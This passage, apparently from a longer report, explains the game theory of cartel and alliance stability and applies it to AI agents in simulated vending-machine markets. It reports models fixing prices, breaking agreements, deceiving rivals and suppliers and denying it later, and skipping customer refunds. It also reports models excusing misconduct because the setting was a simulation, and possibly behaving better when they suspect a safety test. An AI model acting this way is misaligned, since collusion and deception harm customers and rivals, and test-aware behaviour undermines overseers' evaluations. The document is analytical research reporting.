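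Some partial cartels also survive under gamma. With six sellers, five can maintain a cartel while the sixth stays outside. Each member earns 3.2, and one that left would earn only 2.9 because the other four would split up and act alone. With seven sellers, a cartel of six fails because its members would earn 2.7 each but could earn 3 each by splitting into two groups of three. With twelve sellers, a group of seven and a group of five can coexist.

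A cartel could put the gamma rule into its agreement by declaring that the agreement ends if anyone leaves. In the three-seller market, A and B would follow this clause willingly, but in a six-seller market the remaining members might not. Each member of the full cartel earns 6, and a seller that left would earn 16 if the other five stayed together. Those five would earn 3.2 each, compared with 2.9 if they separated, so they would prefer to ignore the clause. To make the threat credible, the members would need something beyond their control to dissolve the cartel, such as a platform that automatically closed the cartel's account when anyone left.

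Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, objects that such rules are ad hoc and that the outsiders' reactions are short-sighted. The rules fix the response to a departure in advance, but a careful leaver would work out what the remaining agents would want to do.

### Following the chain of reactions

An agent is farsighted if it judges a move by where the whole chain of reactions will lead. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (Chwe, 1993) develops a theory for coalitions that act publicly and cannot make binding contracts. Each coalition considers that another may react to its move, a third may react to that, and so on without limit.

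In the three-seller market, the same reasoning also applies after the pair splits. The three sellers then earn 9 each, so they have a reason to form the cartel again, which would bring C back to 12. C earns 4 more than in the cartel while the pair lasts, and 3 less between the split and the cartel's return. It therefore gains from leaving if the pair lasts more than three-quarters as long as the competition that follows.

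*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) rules out such a return. In its theory, all agents start in one coalition, and groups can break up but never merge. A leaver has to predict which arrangement will last, knowing that any group may split further. For a market like the three-seller one, Ray and Vohra found that the full cartel survives with two, three, four or nine sellers but not with five to eight.

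| Groups | Profit of each group | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 36 | 7.2 |
| Four and one | 16 | 4 in the group, 16 alone |
| Two pairs and one | 9 | 4.5 in a pair, 9 alone |
| All separate | 4 | 4 |

If one seller leaves, the other four earn 4 each and can do better by dividing into two pairs. These pairs last because a seller that left its partner would earn 5.76 only until the other pair also split, which would leave everyone with 4. The original leaver can therefore expect 9, more than the 7.2 it earned in the full cartel.

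With four sellers, if any one leaves the cartel, all four end up acting alone. Each would then earn 5.76 instead of 9, so nobody leaves. With nine sellers, no lasting arrangement gives a leaver more than the 4 it earns in the full cartel. Ray and Vohra leave open whether the pattern repeats in larger markets. They also acknowledge that their leaver is optimistic, because it expects the lasting arrangement that suits it best.

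Bloch starts instead with separate sellers, who propose coalitions in a fixed order. Members of a coalition can never leave it, and a seller can also commit to staying alone. Suppose the first of six sellers commits to staying alone. If the second did the same, the other four would not form a cartel, because they would earn 2.25 each in it and 2.9 each separately. The second seller would then also earn 2.9. It does better by joining the other four in a cartel of five, where each member earns 3.2. The first seller earns 16, only because it committed first.

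Ray and Vohra's 1999 theory has a similar procedure but lets agents bargain over their shares as well. They found that the sellers form a single cartel while L of them stay alone, where L is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, for which

n − L ≤ (L + 2)².

If there are four or fewer sellers, all of them join the cartel. With ten sellers, nine join, and with 100, 92 join. With five, once one has committed to staying alone, the other four earn 4 each whether or not they form a cartel, so Bloch's model allows either result. In Ray and Vohra's version, the four do form a cartel, because delay reduces payoffs and whoever proposes the cartel can therefore keep slightly more than an equal share.

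These cartels are far larger than the three-member cartel in d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, mainly because members can't leave, though the type of market also differs. Cartel size also depends on the starting point. With nine sellers, the 1997 theory predicts a full cartel, while the 1999 theory predicts a cartel of eight and one outsider. Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, instead build coalitions through agreements between two parties at a time. In their model, the full cartel always forms if there are enough sellers and they are patient enough.

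Exit among AI agents is hard to predict without knowing whether the platform lets them leave, rejoin or commit to staying out. The type of competition also matters. If sellers of identical goods competed on price, a leaver would earn nothing whether or not the others stayed in the coalition.

### Whether AI agents reason this way

Neither the pricing experiments nor the auctions with language-model agents tested what happens when a member openly leaves a cartel. Guo and colleagues let agents move between groups, but their formula based an agent's earnings only on its own group, so a leaver did not need to predict how the others would regroup. The evidence on whether agents make such predictions is therefore indirect.

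In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested how many steps of reasoning about an opponent four language models could manage. In one game, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and earn that amount, with a bonus of 24 for naming exactly 2 less than the other. A player that doesn't reason about its opponent names 70. One that expects this names 68, one that expects 68 names 66, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar designed four games in which each depth of reasoning, up to ten steps, leads to a different choice.

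When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose correctly in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in only 41% to 54%, and its errors usually came from stopping one reasoning step short. Most errors came from taking the wrong number of steps rather than from choosing the wrong response at any step.

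The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. The table gives the range across the four models when those moves contained the least noise.

| Game | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Naming a number from 50 to 70 | 81–91% |
| Five players in a ring, each trying to undercut a neighbour | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 10–18% |
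| Two players claiming shares of 20 units | 1–3% |

The last game is the closest to bargaining within a coalition. The models also tended to reason too far when their opponent did not reason at all, even though they had correctly predicted its behavior. A cartel member that made this mistake might stay to avoid a break-up that its less sophisticated partners would never start.

Leaving the three-seller cartel takes comparatively little depth of reasoning. C only has to see that the remaining pair would rather split up. These models could probably work that out if they knew everyone's profits, and stronger models are now available. But Zhang and Sarkar's players chose simultaneously, whereas exit involves a sequence of public moves. An agent can predict simultaneous choices well and still fail to consider what others will do after it leaves.

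Foresight may also depend on training. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes strategic reasoning as distinctive because an agent must anticipate others' actions and judge how they affect its own decision. According to the paper, self-play, in which a model trains by playing against itself, has been particularly effective for such tasks.

The theories also assume that agents know one another's payoffs, and a small error about those payoffs can lead an agent to the wrong decision. Suppose that A and B would save 3 in fixed costs by sharing a warehouse. As a pair they would have 19, or 9.5 each, so they would stay together and C could leave and earn 16. C would need to know about the warehouse to foresee this. Deshpande and Jacobson's firms could not see each rival's output, so they could only have estimated whether the remaining members of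 a cartel would be better off together.

A leaver also cannot assume that the others will react. Lee's Gemini agents, for example, usually did not respond to a new undercut. If A and B continued to produce 2 units each, C would keep earning 16. Leaving would then be the right choice, and a more farsighted agent that stayed because it expected A and B to split would be mistaken.

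## Cheating on an agreement in repeated play

A seller that openly leaves the three-seller cartel earns 16 until the others react. It can earn the same 16 by doubling its output from 2 units to 4 while still claiming to keep the agreement. No promise would prevent this if the sellers met only once. But when they meet every week, the others can stop cooperating after a breach, so a member tempted to cheat has to weigh one week of higher earnings against many weeks of lower earnings.

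### When a cartel enforces itself

Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit compared with this round's, where profits are again per round. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one round later and 8.1 if it comes two rounds later. Suppose each seller produces 2 units as long as everyone has done so, and 3 units forever after any breach. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. James Friedman showed in 1971 that threats of this kind can sustain a cartel without a contract.

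A member that complies earns 12 in every round. One that cheats earns 16 once and 9 in every later round, so it gains 4 now and loses 3 per round from then on. The later rounds have a total weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as profitable as cheating if

3 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which gives δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. A seller that doesn't mind waiting, but thinks the platform may close the market at any time, will comply if it expects at least 4/3 more rounds on average. At a loss of 3 per round, that is just enough to cancel the gain of 4.

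The threat is partly credible. Producing 3 units each is the Nash equilibrium, so no seller has to act against its own interest to punish a cheater. However, all three would gain by forgiving the breach and returning to the agreement, and a seller that expects quick forgiveness will cheat. One round of competition reduces the cheater's profit by only 3, less than it gained by cheating. Two rounds are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.76.

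Sellers that are too impatient to sustain the full cartel can agree to restrict output less. If each produces 2.5 units, the price is 4.5 and each earns 11.25. A cheater earns the most, 12.25, by producing 3.5 units. It gains 1 in that round and loses 2.25 in each later round, so a δ of 0.31 is enough to deter it.

### More members

With more members, each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit and more to gain by cheating. The effect is easiest to see when n sellers of identical goods name prices. Each member of the cartel earns 36/n per round. A cheater that asks slightly less than the agreed price takes almost the whole 36 for one round and earns nothing afterwards, because competition then drives the price down to cost. Complying forever is worth 36/n divided by (1 − δ), so members comply if

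36/n ≥ 36 × (1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table compares this threshold with the one for sellers that choose quantities, worked out as in the three-seller case.

| Members | Lowest δ if they choose quantities | Lowest δ if they name prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Price competition increases both the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it. With two sellers, the punishment matters slightly more, so the cartel is a little easier to sustain. With three or more, the temptation matters more, so the cartel is harder to sustain. Sellers that set prices also can't make cheating less attractive by agreeing on a lower price, because the gain from cheating and the later loss from punishment shrink in the same proportion.

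These thresholds are fairly easy to meet. Three price-setting agents need to expect only two more rounds on average to sustain a cartel. If they can change prices daily for a year, impatience is unlikely to break up the cartel, so any obstacles to collusion must have other causes.

### Breaches that are hard to see

A cheater keeps earning 16 until the others notice. If that takes m rounds, the condition becomes δ^m ≥ 4/7. The lowest δ that sustains the cartel rises from 0.57 to 0.76 when members notice after two rounds, and to 0.87 when they notice after four.

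Members may also mistake weak demand for a breach. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem for sellers that see only the market price. In their model, whenever the price drops below a set level, the sellers compete for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the cartel.

Suppose that in one round out of ten, a slump lowers the price just as a breach would, ignoring the profit lost to the slump itself. If members respond to any such drop by competing forever, the cartel needs a δ of at least 0.63 and lasts ten rounds on average. If slumps occurred in more than three rounds out of seven, the cartel could not hold however patient its members were, because a loyal member would have too little future profit to protect.

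Shorter punishments let the cartel recover. If δ is 0.9, three rounds of competition after each price drop are enough to deter cheating, while two fall just short. With three-round punishments, high prices last ten rounds on average before the next three rounds of competition. No member of this cartel ever cheats, and they all know that a slump sets off each price war, but cheating would become safe if they didn't respond to low prices. A collapse in prices among trading agents therefore doesn't prove that one of them broke the agreement.

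### A known last round

The argument for complying works only if another round is always possible. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to comply in it, so all three sellers produce 3 units. Cheating in the round before then brings no extra punishment, because the sellers will compete in the last round whatever they do. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A cartel of perfectly rational sellers with a known closing date should therefore never start.

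In a long game, a seller may gain very little by cheating. If its two partners follow the grim trigger for 365 daily rounds, a patient seller can gain at most 4, by cheating on the final day. That is about 0.01 per round, and an agent that ignores such small gains would keep to the agreement all year. Doubt about the other players can also help sustain cooperation. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that selfish players of a long prisoner's dilemma may cooperate until near the end if each sees a small chance that the other will cooperate until betrayed.

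### The vending-machine games of February to June 2026

The longest series of experiments on broken agreements uses the vending-machine simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. According to the prompt, the model will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year.

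Vending-Bench Arena places several vending machines, each run by an AI model, at the same location. The models may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. They also know the closing date, after which a reputation is worth nothing, so the theory of repeated games with a known last round applies almost exactly.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told another rival it was coordinating with GPT-5.2. It wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" when the others agreed.

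The agreement covered only retail prices. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus also "deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers" and denied this months later, as Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. None of this broke the agreement, and it may have complemented it. If everyone charges the same price, the seller with the cheapest supplies earns the most on each sale, and rivals with high costs have less room to undercut.

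Models differed in how readily they joined cartels. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes how GPT-5.5 won an arena round simply by offering lower prices. In the same piece, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that Claude models "love to do price cartels". In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did.

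Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) compares Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over five arena games. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both. GPT-5.5 was like a seller outside a cartel, which benefits when the members keep their prices high, but five games are too few to show that this is why it did better.

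Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. Even after adjusting for the difference in volume, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

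### Broken truces in July, and none to break in September

In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Over all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 was not necessarily the least reliable partner, because it may have made more agreements than the others.

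The models faced little outside enforcement. They could email a complaint to management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every complaint received the same automated reply and led to no further action. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of the products.

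Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler and used discounts to pressure its competitors. Supplying a rival can serve the same purpose as a price agreement without depending on the rival's promise, because the wholesaler can raise the rival's costs or withhold stock if the rival charges too little. In June, Fable 5 had written that such a plan would bring a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

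It is harder to say whether breaking agreements was profitable. TechRepublic and Vending Times both give $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the competitive games, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as its average when it ran a machine alone. TechRepublic also reports that Sol won in the arena, even though it paid customers $655 in refunds while Opus 5 paid $8.54. The model that broke the most agreements therefore does not seem to have gained the most.

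Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games in September, and none of them colluded. However, Andon Labs found that all three lied to suppliers and that Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

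The three models made a total of $26,554 in an average arena game, compared with a total of $34,200 when each had a location to itself. If demand is similar at every location, three machines sharing a location could hardly earn more than three machines without competitors, so even a perfect cartel would have raised the models' total balance by at most about 29%. This limit is rough because a model's solo result also depends on how well it buys and manages its stock.

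### A cartel that ended when a member noticed a breach

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to run the same kind of simulation with 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. Some agents operated alone, while others competed in markets of four and could email one another. Soltes and Jung told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

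In one market, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate, apparently after the street where their machines stood. It broke up when one member discovered that another was charging less than the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". This is how a grim trigger is supposed to work, in that the cheater profits until somebody notices, and then cooperation ends. But this is one episode, and the threat of retaliation evidently did not deter the cheater.

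The Harvard simulation also charged agents for the text they generated, including their reasoning. To save money, agents began dismissing most refund requests from customers, often without review. Similar cost-cutting could weaken a cartel, because an agent that checks its rivals' prices less often will take longer to notice a breach, which raises the δ needed to prevent one.

### When all the members cheat at once

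A cheater earns 16 in the three-seller market only if the other two comply. If more than one member doubles its output in the same round, the price falls too far for any of them to earn that much.

| Members that produce 4 units | Price | Each cheater earns | Each loyal member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 12 |
| One | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | – |

Copies of one model may normally cheat on an agreement at the same time, which would rarely happen by chance among sellers that decided independently. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

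Anthropic attributes this to the similarity between agents that share the same model, software and context. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". This similarity would also defeat any plan to cheat just before the others do. If each agent expects its partners to defect in the last round and decides to defect one round earlier, all of them will defect in the second-to-last round.

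Identical agents could in principle benefit from being identical. An agent certain that its two partners would make the same choice it did would compare a payoff of 12 for complying with 0 for cheating, and would comply. The definition of a Nash equilibrium excludes this reasoning because it holds the others' choices fixed while one agent changes its own. Anthropic's agents evidently either did not reason this way or did not trust the conclusion.

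Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. If the players know when the game will end, defecting in the same round doesn't show that they are irrational, since backward induction leads every player to defect from the start. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents were alike than that they reasoned badly.

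### One seller that learns only from results

A cartel may also face a seller that never considers the long run. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study what happens to a high price that AI agents have set together when one seller's owner starts setting prices by hand. They assume the owner learns from results by a no-regret method.

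Regret is the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by charging the single best fixed price throughout, with its rivals' prices unchanged. If a seller earned 20 over 100 rounds but would have earned 30 at the best fixed price, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A method is no-regret if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the rivals do. Because regret is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed, it ignores any punishment that a price cut would provoke, so a no-regret seller in a cartel soon starts to undercut.

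In the paper's model, N sellers with no costs name prices between 0 and 1 in each round. The cheapest seller serves the whole market, and sellers that tie for the lowest price share it. The AI agents' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Collina and colleagues prove that if a seller with no more than the median profit switches to a no-regret method, the average market price falls to at most

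(ln N + 1)/N,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The main steps are easy to follow for three sellers that share a price of 1 equally, so that each earns 1/3 per round. Since they were in equilibrium, the seller that switches can't end up earning more than about 1/3. Since it has almost no regret, no fixed price would have earned it more than about 1/3 either. A fixed price of 2/3 can therefore have been the lowest in at most half of the rounds, or it would have earned more. By the same argument, the rivals' lowest price can have exceeded 1/2 in at most two-thirds of the rounds. Applying this limit to every price from 0 to 1 and adding up gives an average of at most (ln 3 + 1)/3, or 0.70.

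| Sellers | Highest average price after one seller switches |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

One stubborn seller can ruin a large cartel, but three sellers might still keep 70% of the monopoly price. The outcome also depends on how the agents punish a price cut. If they charge 0 forever, the price falls to 0. If they charge 1/N, a seller that undercuts them earns almost 1/N per round, which is no more than its share of the cartel, so it has no reason to cheat. If it undercuts them anyway, the price stays near 1/N. Collina and colleagues design more complex threats that keep the price close to the upper limit when there are many sellers.

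If M sellers switch, the price falls to at most M/e^(M−1), whoever they are and whatever strategies the others follow. That limit is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. The formula sets no limit when only one seller switches, which is why the first theorem covers only a seller whose profit is no higher than the median.

An important exception is that the price can stay high, however many sellers there are, if the agents can tell which seller has switched and adapt to it. Agents that email each other and know who runs which machine might well be able to do this. The theorem also assumes that the agents were in equilibrium before anyone switched, which doesn't seem true of the vending-machine cartels. Laboratory results on mixed markets vary. The paper cites two studies in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents, and another in which prices were lower in markets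 that mixed people and AI agents than in markets of people alone.

### Did the models behave as the theory predicts?

Backward induction predicts no lasting cartel in a game with a known final day. Models formed cartels in most of these experiments, but this alone doesn't contradict the theory, since a seller loses no money by proposing a price floor. If it expects its rivals to believe the proposal, it can undercut the floor at once, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The theory has a harder time explaining why some members agreed to a floor and kept to it, unless they expected the others to cooperate for a while.

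Sol's early breach is also hard to explain if Sol was a patient cartel member. With most of a year left, each of the three price-setting sellers would lose far more than it gained by cheating if that ended the cartel. Sol may have thought that the others wouldn't notice or retaliate, or it may have given too little thought to later months. Researchers could test this by hiding the closing date from some groups of agents and comparing when they cheat. A patient, calculating agent should cheat mostly near the end if it knows the date, and much less if it doesn't.

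The models may also have pursued a different goal from the one in the theory. TechRepublic describes the July task as making more money than the other models, whereas Andon Labs describes scores as individual. If a model is trying only to maximize its lead, it gains nothing from a cartel that adds 3 to everyone's profit. Cheating puts it 8 ahead of each rival in one round, and the competition that follows does not reduce that lead, so no value of δ could sustain the cartel.

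Opus 5 took part in cartels in every game, while its successor, Opus 5.5, took part in none under similar rules. Incentives cannot explain this difference. The rivals had also changed, but Opus 5.5 repeatedly considered collusion and rejected it, so its training is the more likely cause. Any forecast of whether an agent will cheat on a cartel therefore has to consider first whether its model would join one.

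### Awareness of being in a simulation

There is some evidence that the models colluded and cheated because they knew nobody could be hurt. Opus 4.6 wrote of "in-game time" and called the exercise a simulation, according to Claude World. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs thinks such awareness often helped it justify misconduct. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, quoted by Tangermann, says models now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation".

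But the models' awareness that they were in a simulation does not explain which rules they broke. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later pursued it in the same run, yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. If it had ignored ethics because nothing was real, it should have been willing to commit the fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect the conduct. That would be a worrying trait in a cartel member, because the threat of retaliation deters hidden breaches least.

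A model's awareness that the arena is a game can help to explain why it was willing to fix prices, but not why it then made or broke a particular agreement. The logic of repeated play doesn't require real money, only an agent that wants a high score. A model that treats the arena as a game might follow game theory more closely, since it has fewer scruples.

Shevlin told Sky News, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), that models have usually been through final rounds of alignment testing before their public release, which makes them much harder to provoke into scheming of this kind. The Harvard experiments weaken that reassurance because the 20 models they tested were already on sale. Soltes says the misconduct in those experiments was deliberate and aimed at profit.

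A model that suspects it is in a safety test may also behave better than it would in a real business, so Opus 5.5's refusals, like Opus 5's cartels, might not carry over to one. In July, according to Vending Times, Petersson said it was unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment. Running the same games with prompts and business records that differ in how real they seem would show how much this suspicion changes the models' behaviour, and in which direction.

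## Alliances in contests that only one can win

Members of a cartel can keep cooperating for as long as the market lasts, since all of them earn something in every round. A contest with a single winner rules this out. Two agents may work together to remove a common rival, but once the rival is gone, they have to compete with each other for the prize.

Suppose the platform in the three-seller market announces that it will keep only one seller, which can then earn 36 as a monopolist. If the winner could make a binding promise to pay the losers, the three could bargain over how to divide the 36. But in the contests considered here, the winner takes the whole prize, and nothing enforces a promise to share it.

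### Why each ally should strike first

Suppose A and B each have a strength of 3, and C has a strength of 6. If all three fight one another, each wins with a probability proportional to its strength, so A and B each have a 25% chance and C has 50%. A and B can instead ally and take turns attacking C. Each attack lowers C's strength by 1, and when C is gone, the two allies fight each other on equal terms. If the alliance lasts until then, each ally's chance of winning doubles to 50%.

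However, allies have to leave themselves open to attack by each other. Suppose the ally whose turn it is can eliminate its partner by surprise instead of attacking C, but must then fight C alone.

| C's remaining strength | Traitor's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |

When C has a strength of 1, the ally to move can eliminate C and then win half the time, or betray its partner and win 75% of the time, so it will betray its partner. When C has a strength of 2, the ally to move knows that if it attacks C, its partner will betray it on the next turn and leave it no chance of winning. It does better to betray its partner now and win 60% of the time. The same argument applies at every higher strength, so whoever moves first betrays its partner immediately.

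The traitor then wins only a third of the time, and C's chance rises from 50% to 67%. If a coin toss decides who moves first, each ally can expect to win one time in six, compared with one in four without an alliance. A cartel with a known end date unravels by similar reasoning, but a betrayed cartel member loses only part of its profit, while a betrayed ally in this contest loses everything. Human players also fear being betrayed first. In Diplomacy, a war game, players make and break alliances through conversation, and *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) describes a game in which Germany failed to see a betrayal coming and would otherwise have struck first.

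### Why alliances form all the same

A surprise attack can fail. Suppose that a partner who notices the betrayal in time survives it, and that all three then fight one another. When C has a strength of 1, each ally would win such a fight 3/7 of the time. If surprise succeeds with probability s, betrayal at that point gives the traitor a chance of

0.75s + (3/7)(1 − s),

which is less than the 50% it gets by staying loyal if s is below 2/9, or about 22%. Earlier betrayals pay even less, so the alliance lasts until C is gone. If s is above 2/9, the last ally to move will betray its partner, and the fear of this unravels the alliance from the beginning. Perfectly informed allies in this example therefore never cooperate for a while and then turn on each other.

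An agent that could recognize the signs of a coming betrayal would be harder to surprise, and its alliances would be safer. According to *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, betrayal in Diplomacy tends to follow sudden changes in how positive, polite and structured the allies' messages are. A program that used these cues predicted betrayals better than the players did.

Allies may also be unsure of each other's loyalty. Suppose again that surprise always works, and that A thinks B is loyal with probability p and will otherwise strike on its first turn. A can attack C on its first two turns and betray B when C has a strength of 2. This plan wins 60% of the time if B is loyal. Immediate betrayal wins 33% of the time, so the plan is better if p is above 5/9. Two agents may therefore ally because each hopes to exploit the other's loyalty, in which case betrayal comes late but before their common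 rival is gone.

Refusing to form alliances can also be dangerous. If three players vote one another out, any two can always remove the third, so an agent that refuses every alliance because its partner might later betray it may lose sooner than if it had joined one.

These examples assume that fighting is free. When it costs money, alliances look even less attractive in theory. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, analyse a contest for a prize of 450 in which each side's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. Two allies face one outsider. If the allies win, they either split the prize equally or fight a second contest over it. The table shows what each side can expect to gain after costs in both cases, and when all three compete separately.

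| | Two allies together | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All three compete separately | 100 | 50 |
| Allies split the prize | 100 | 200 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 27 | 288 |

If the allies split the prize, victory is worth 225 to each of them but 450 to the outsider, and each ally would rather leave the spending to the other. Together they spend 50 against the outsider's 100, so they win one time in three. If they have to fight each other for the prize afterwards, each will spend 112.5 on that second contest, which halves the value of victory. They then spend 18 against the outsider's 72 and win one time in five.

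People form alliances anyway, which economists call the alliance puzzle. When Ke and colleagues had students play this game in Munich, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Allies also put less into the contest against the outsider when they expected to fight each other afterwards. An earlier draft of the paper had reported no such reduction, so that effect may not be very robust. In a related experiment, allies could first declare that they would not attack each other, but this did not make a peaceful division more likely.

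Letting people choose their allies seems to help them cooperate. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, found that people in alliances they had chosen were better at resisting the temptation to leave the spending to their partner than people whom the researchers had assigned to alliances. People who intended to spend more than average preferred to compete alone, perhaps because they expected an ally to exploit them.

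### How large an alliance should be

William Riker's size principle, from 1962, applies to contests in which one side wins what the other loses. Riker argued that if the players are rational, fully informed and able to make side payments, they will form only minimum winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. The winners gain only what the losers lose, so a member they don't need takes a share without adding anything. Because players in practice can't be sure how many allies they need, Riker also gave a weaker version of the principle, in which they make a coalition as large as they believe will ensure victory, and no larger.

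In a hypothetical parliament of 100 seats, five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 seats. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority. If coalition partners share power in proportion to their seats, the 26-seat party gets 39% of the power in a coalition with the largest party but 51% in one with the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party also gets a larger share in that coalition than in one with the largest party, so the two form a 51-seat coalition and exclude the largest party.

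The principle doesn't predict which pair will form in the majority game, since all three pairs are minimal. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle objected that the forces that shrink a coalition to its minimum size can't keep it there. Another critic, Eric Browne, noted that leaders who can't count on every vote from their own side have reason to recruit more partners than the minimum.

Riker's assumption about side payments fails when there is a single indivisible prize, since the winner can't divide it among its allies. But the reason for keeping the coalition small becomes stronger, because every extra ally is also a later opponent, as when seven agents vote out one of their number each round until two remain.

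| Agents left | Votes that guarantee an elimination |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

A bloc of four agents facing three outsiders controls the first two votes and can use them to remove two of the outsiders. Five agents are then left, and three votes are enough to remove another. Three members of the bloc can drop the fourth at that point, even though one outsider is still in the game, so each of the four has to wonder whether the other three are already planning to.

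Language models have recognized that allies must eventually compete when only one can win. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by a programmer known as lechmazur, had eight models at a time vote one another out, with the eliminated players choosing the winner from the last two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trying to break up a group, warned that "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy." In another game, the same model decided to drop its closest ally as "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds." The programmer picked these quotations for entertainment from games with models of early 2025, so they show that models can reason this way but not how often they do.

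### Giving resources to an ally

An agent may gain by strengthening an ally even if the ally gives nothing back. Kovenock and Roberson (2007) showed in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with Application to the Economics of Alliances* that such a gift can benefit both allies, because the common opponent shifts some of its forces from fighting the giver to fighting the recipient. Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, worked out when such gifts help, and compared them with other forms of alliance.

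In a General Lotto game, two sides spread their budgets over several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins its value. Each side randomises so that the other can't predict its choices, and only has to keep to its budget on average. If a player has a budget of X, its opponent sends Y against it, and the contests are worth V in total, the player's expected payoff is

V × X/(2Y) if X is at most Y, and V × (1 − Y/(2X)) if X is larger.

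Shah and Marden consider two players who fight the same adversary over separate sets of contests. The adversary has a budget of 1 and divides it between the two sets to earn as much as it can. In their example, Player 1 has a budget of 0.4 and contests worth 12, while Player 2 has a budget of 1.6 and contests worth 10. The table applies their formulas to two possible gifts from Player 2 to Player 1.

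| | No gift | Gift of 0.2 | Gift of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
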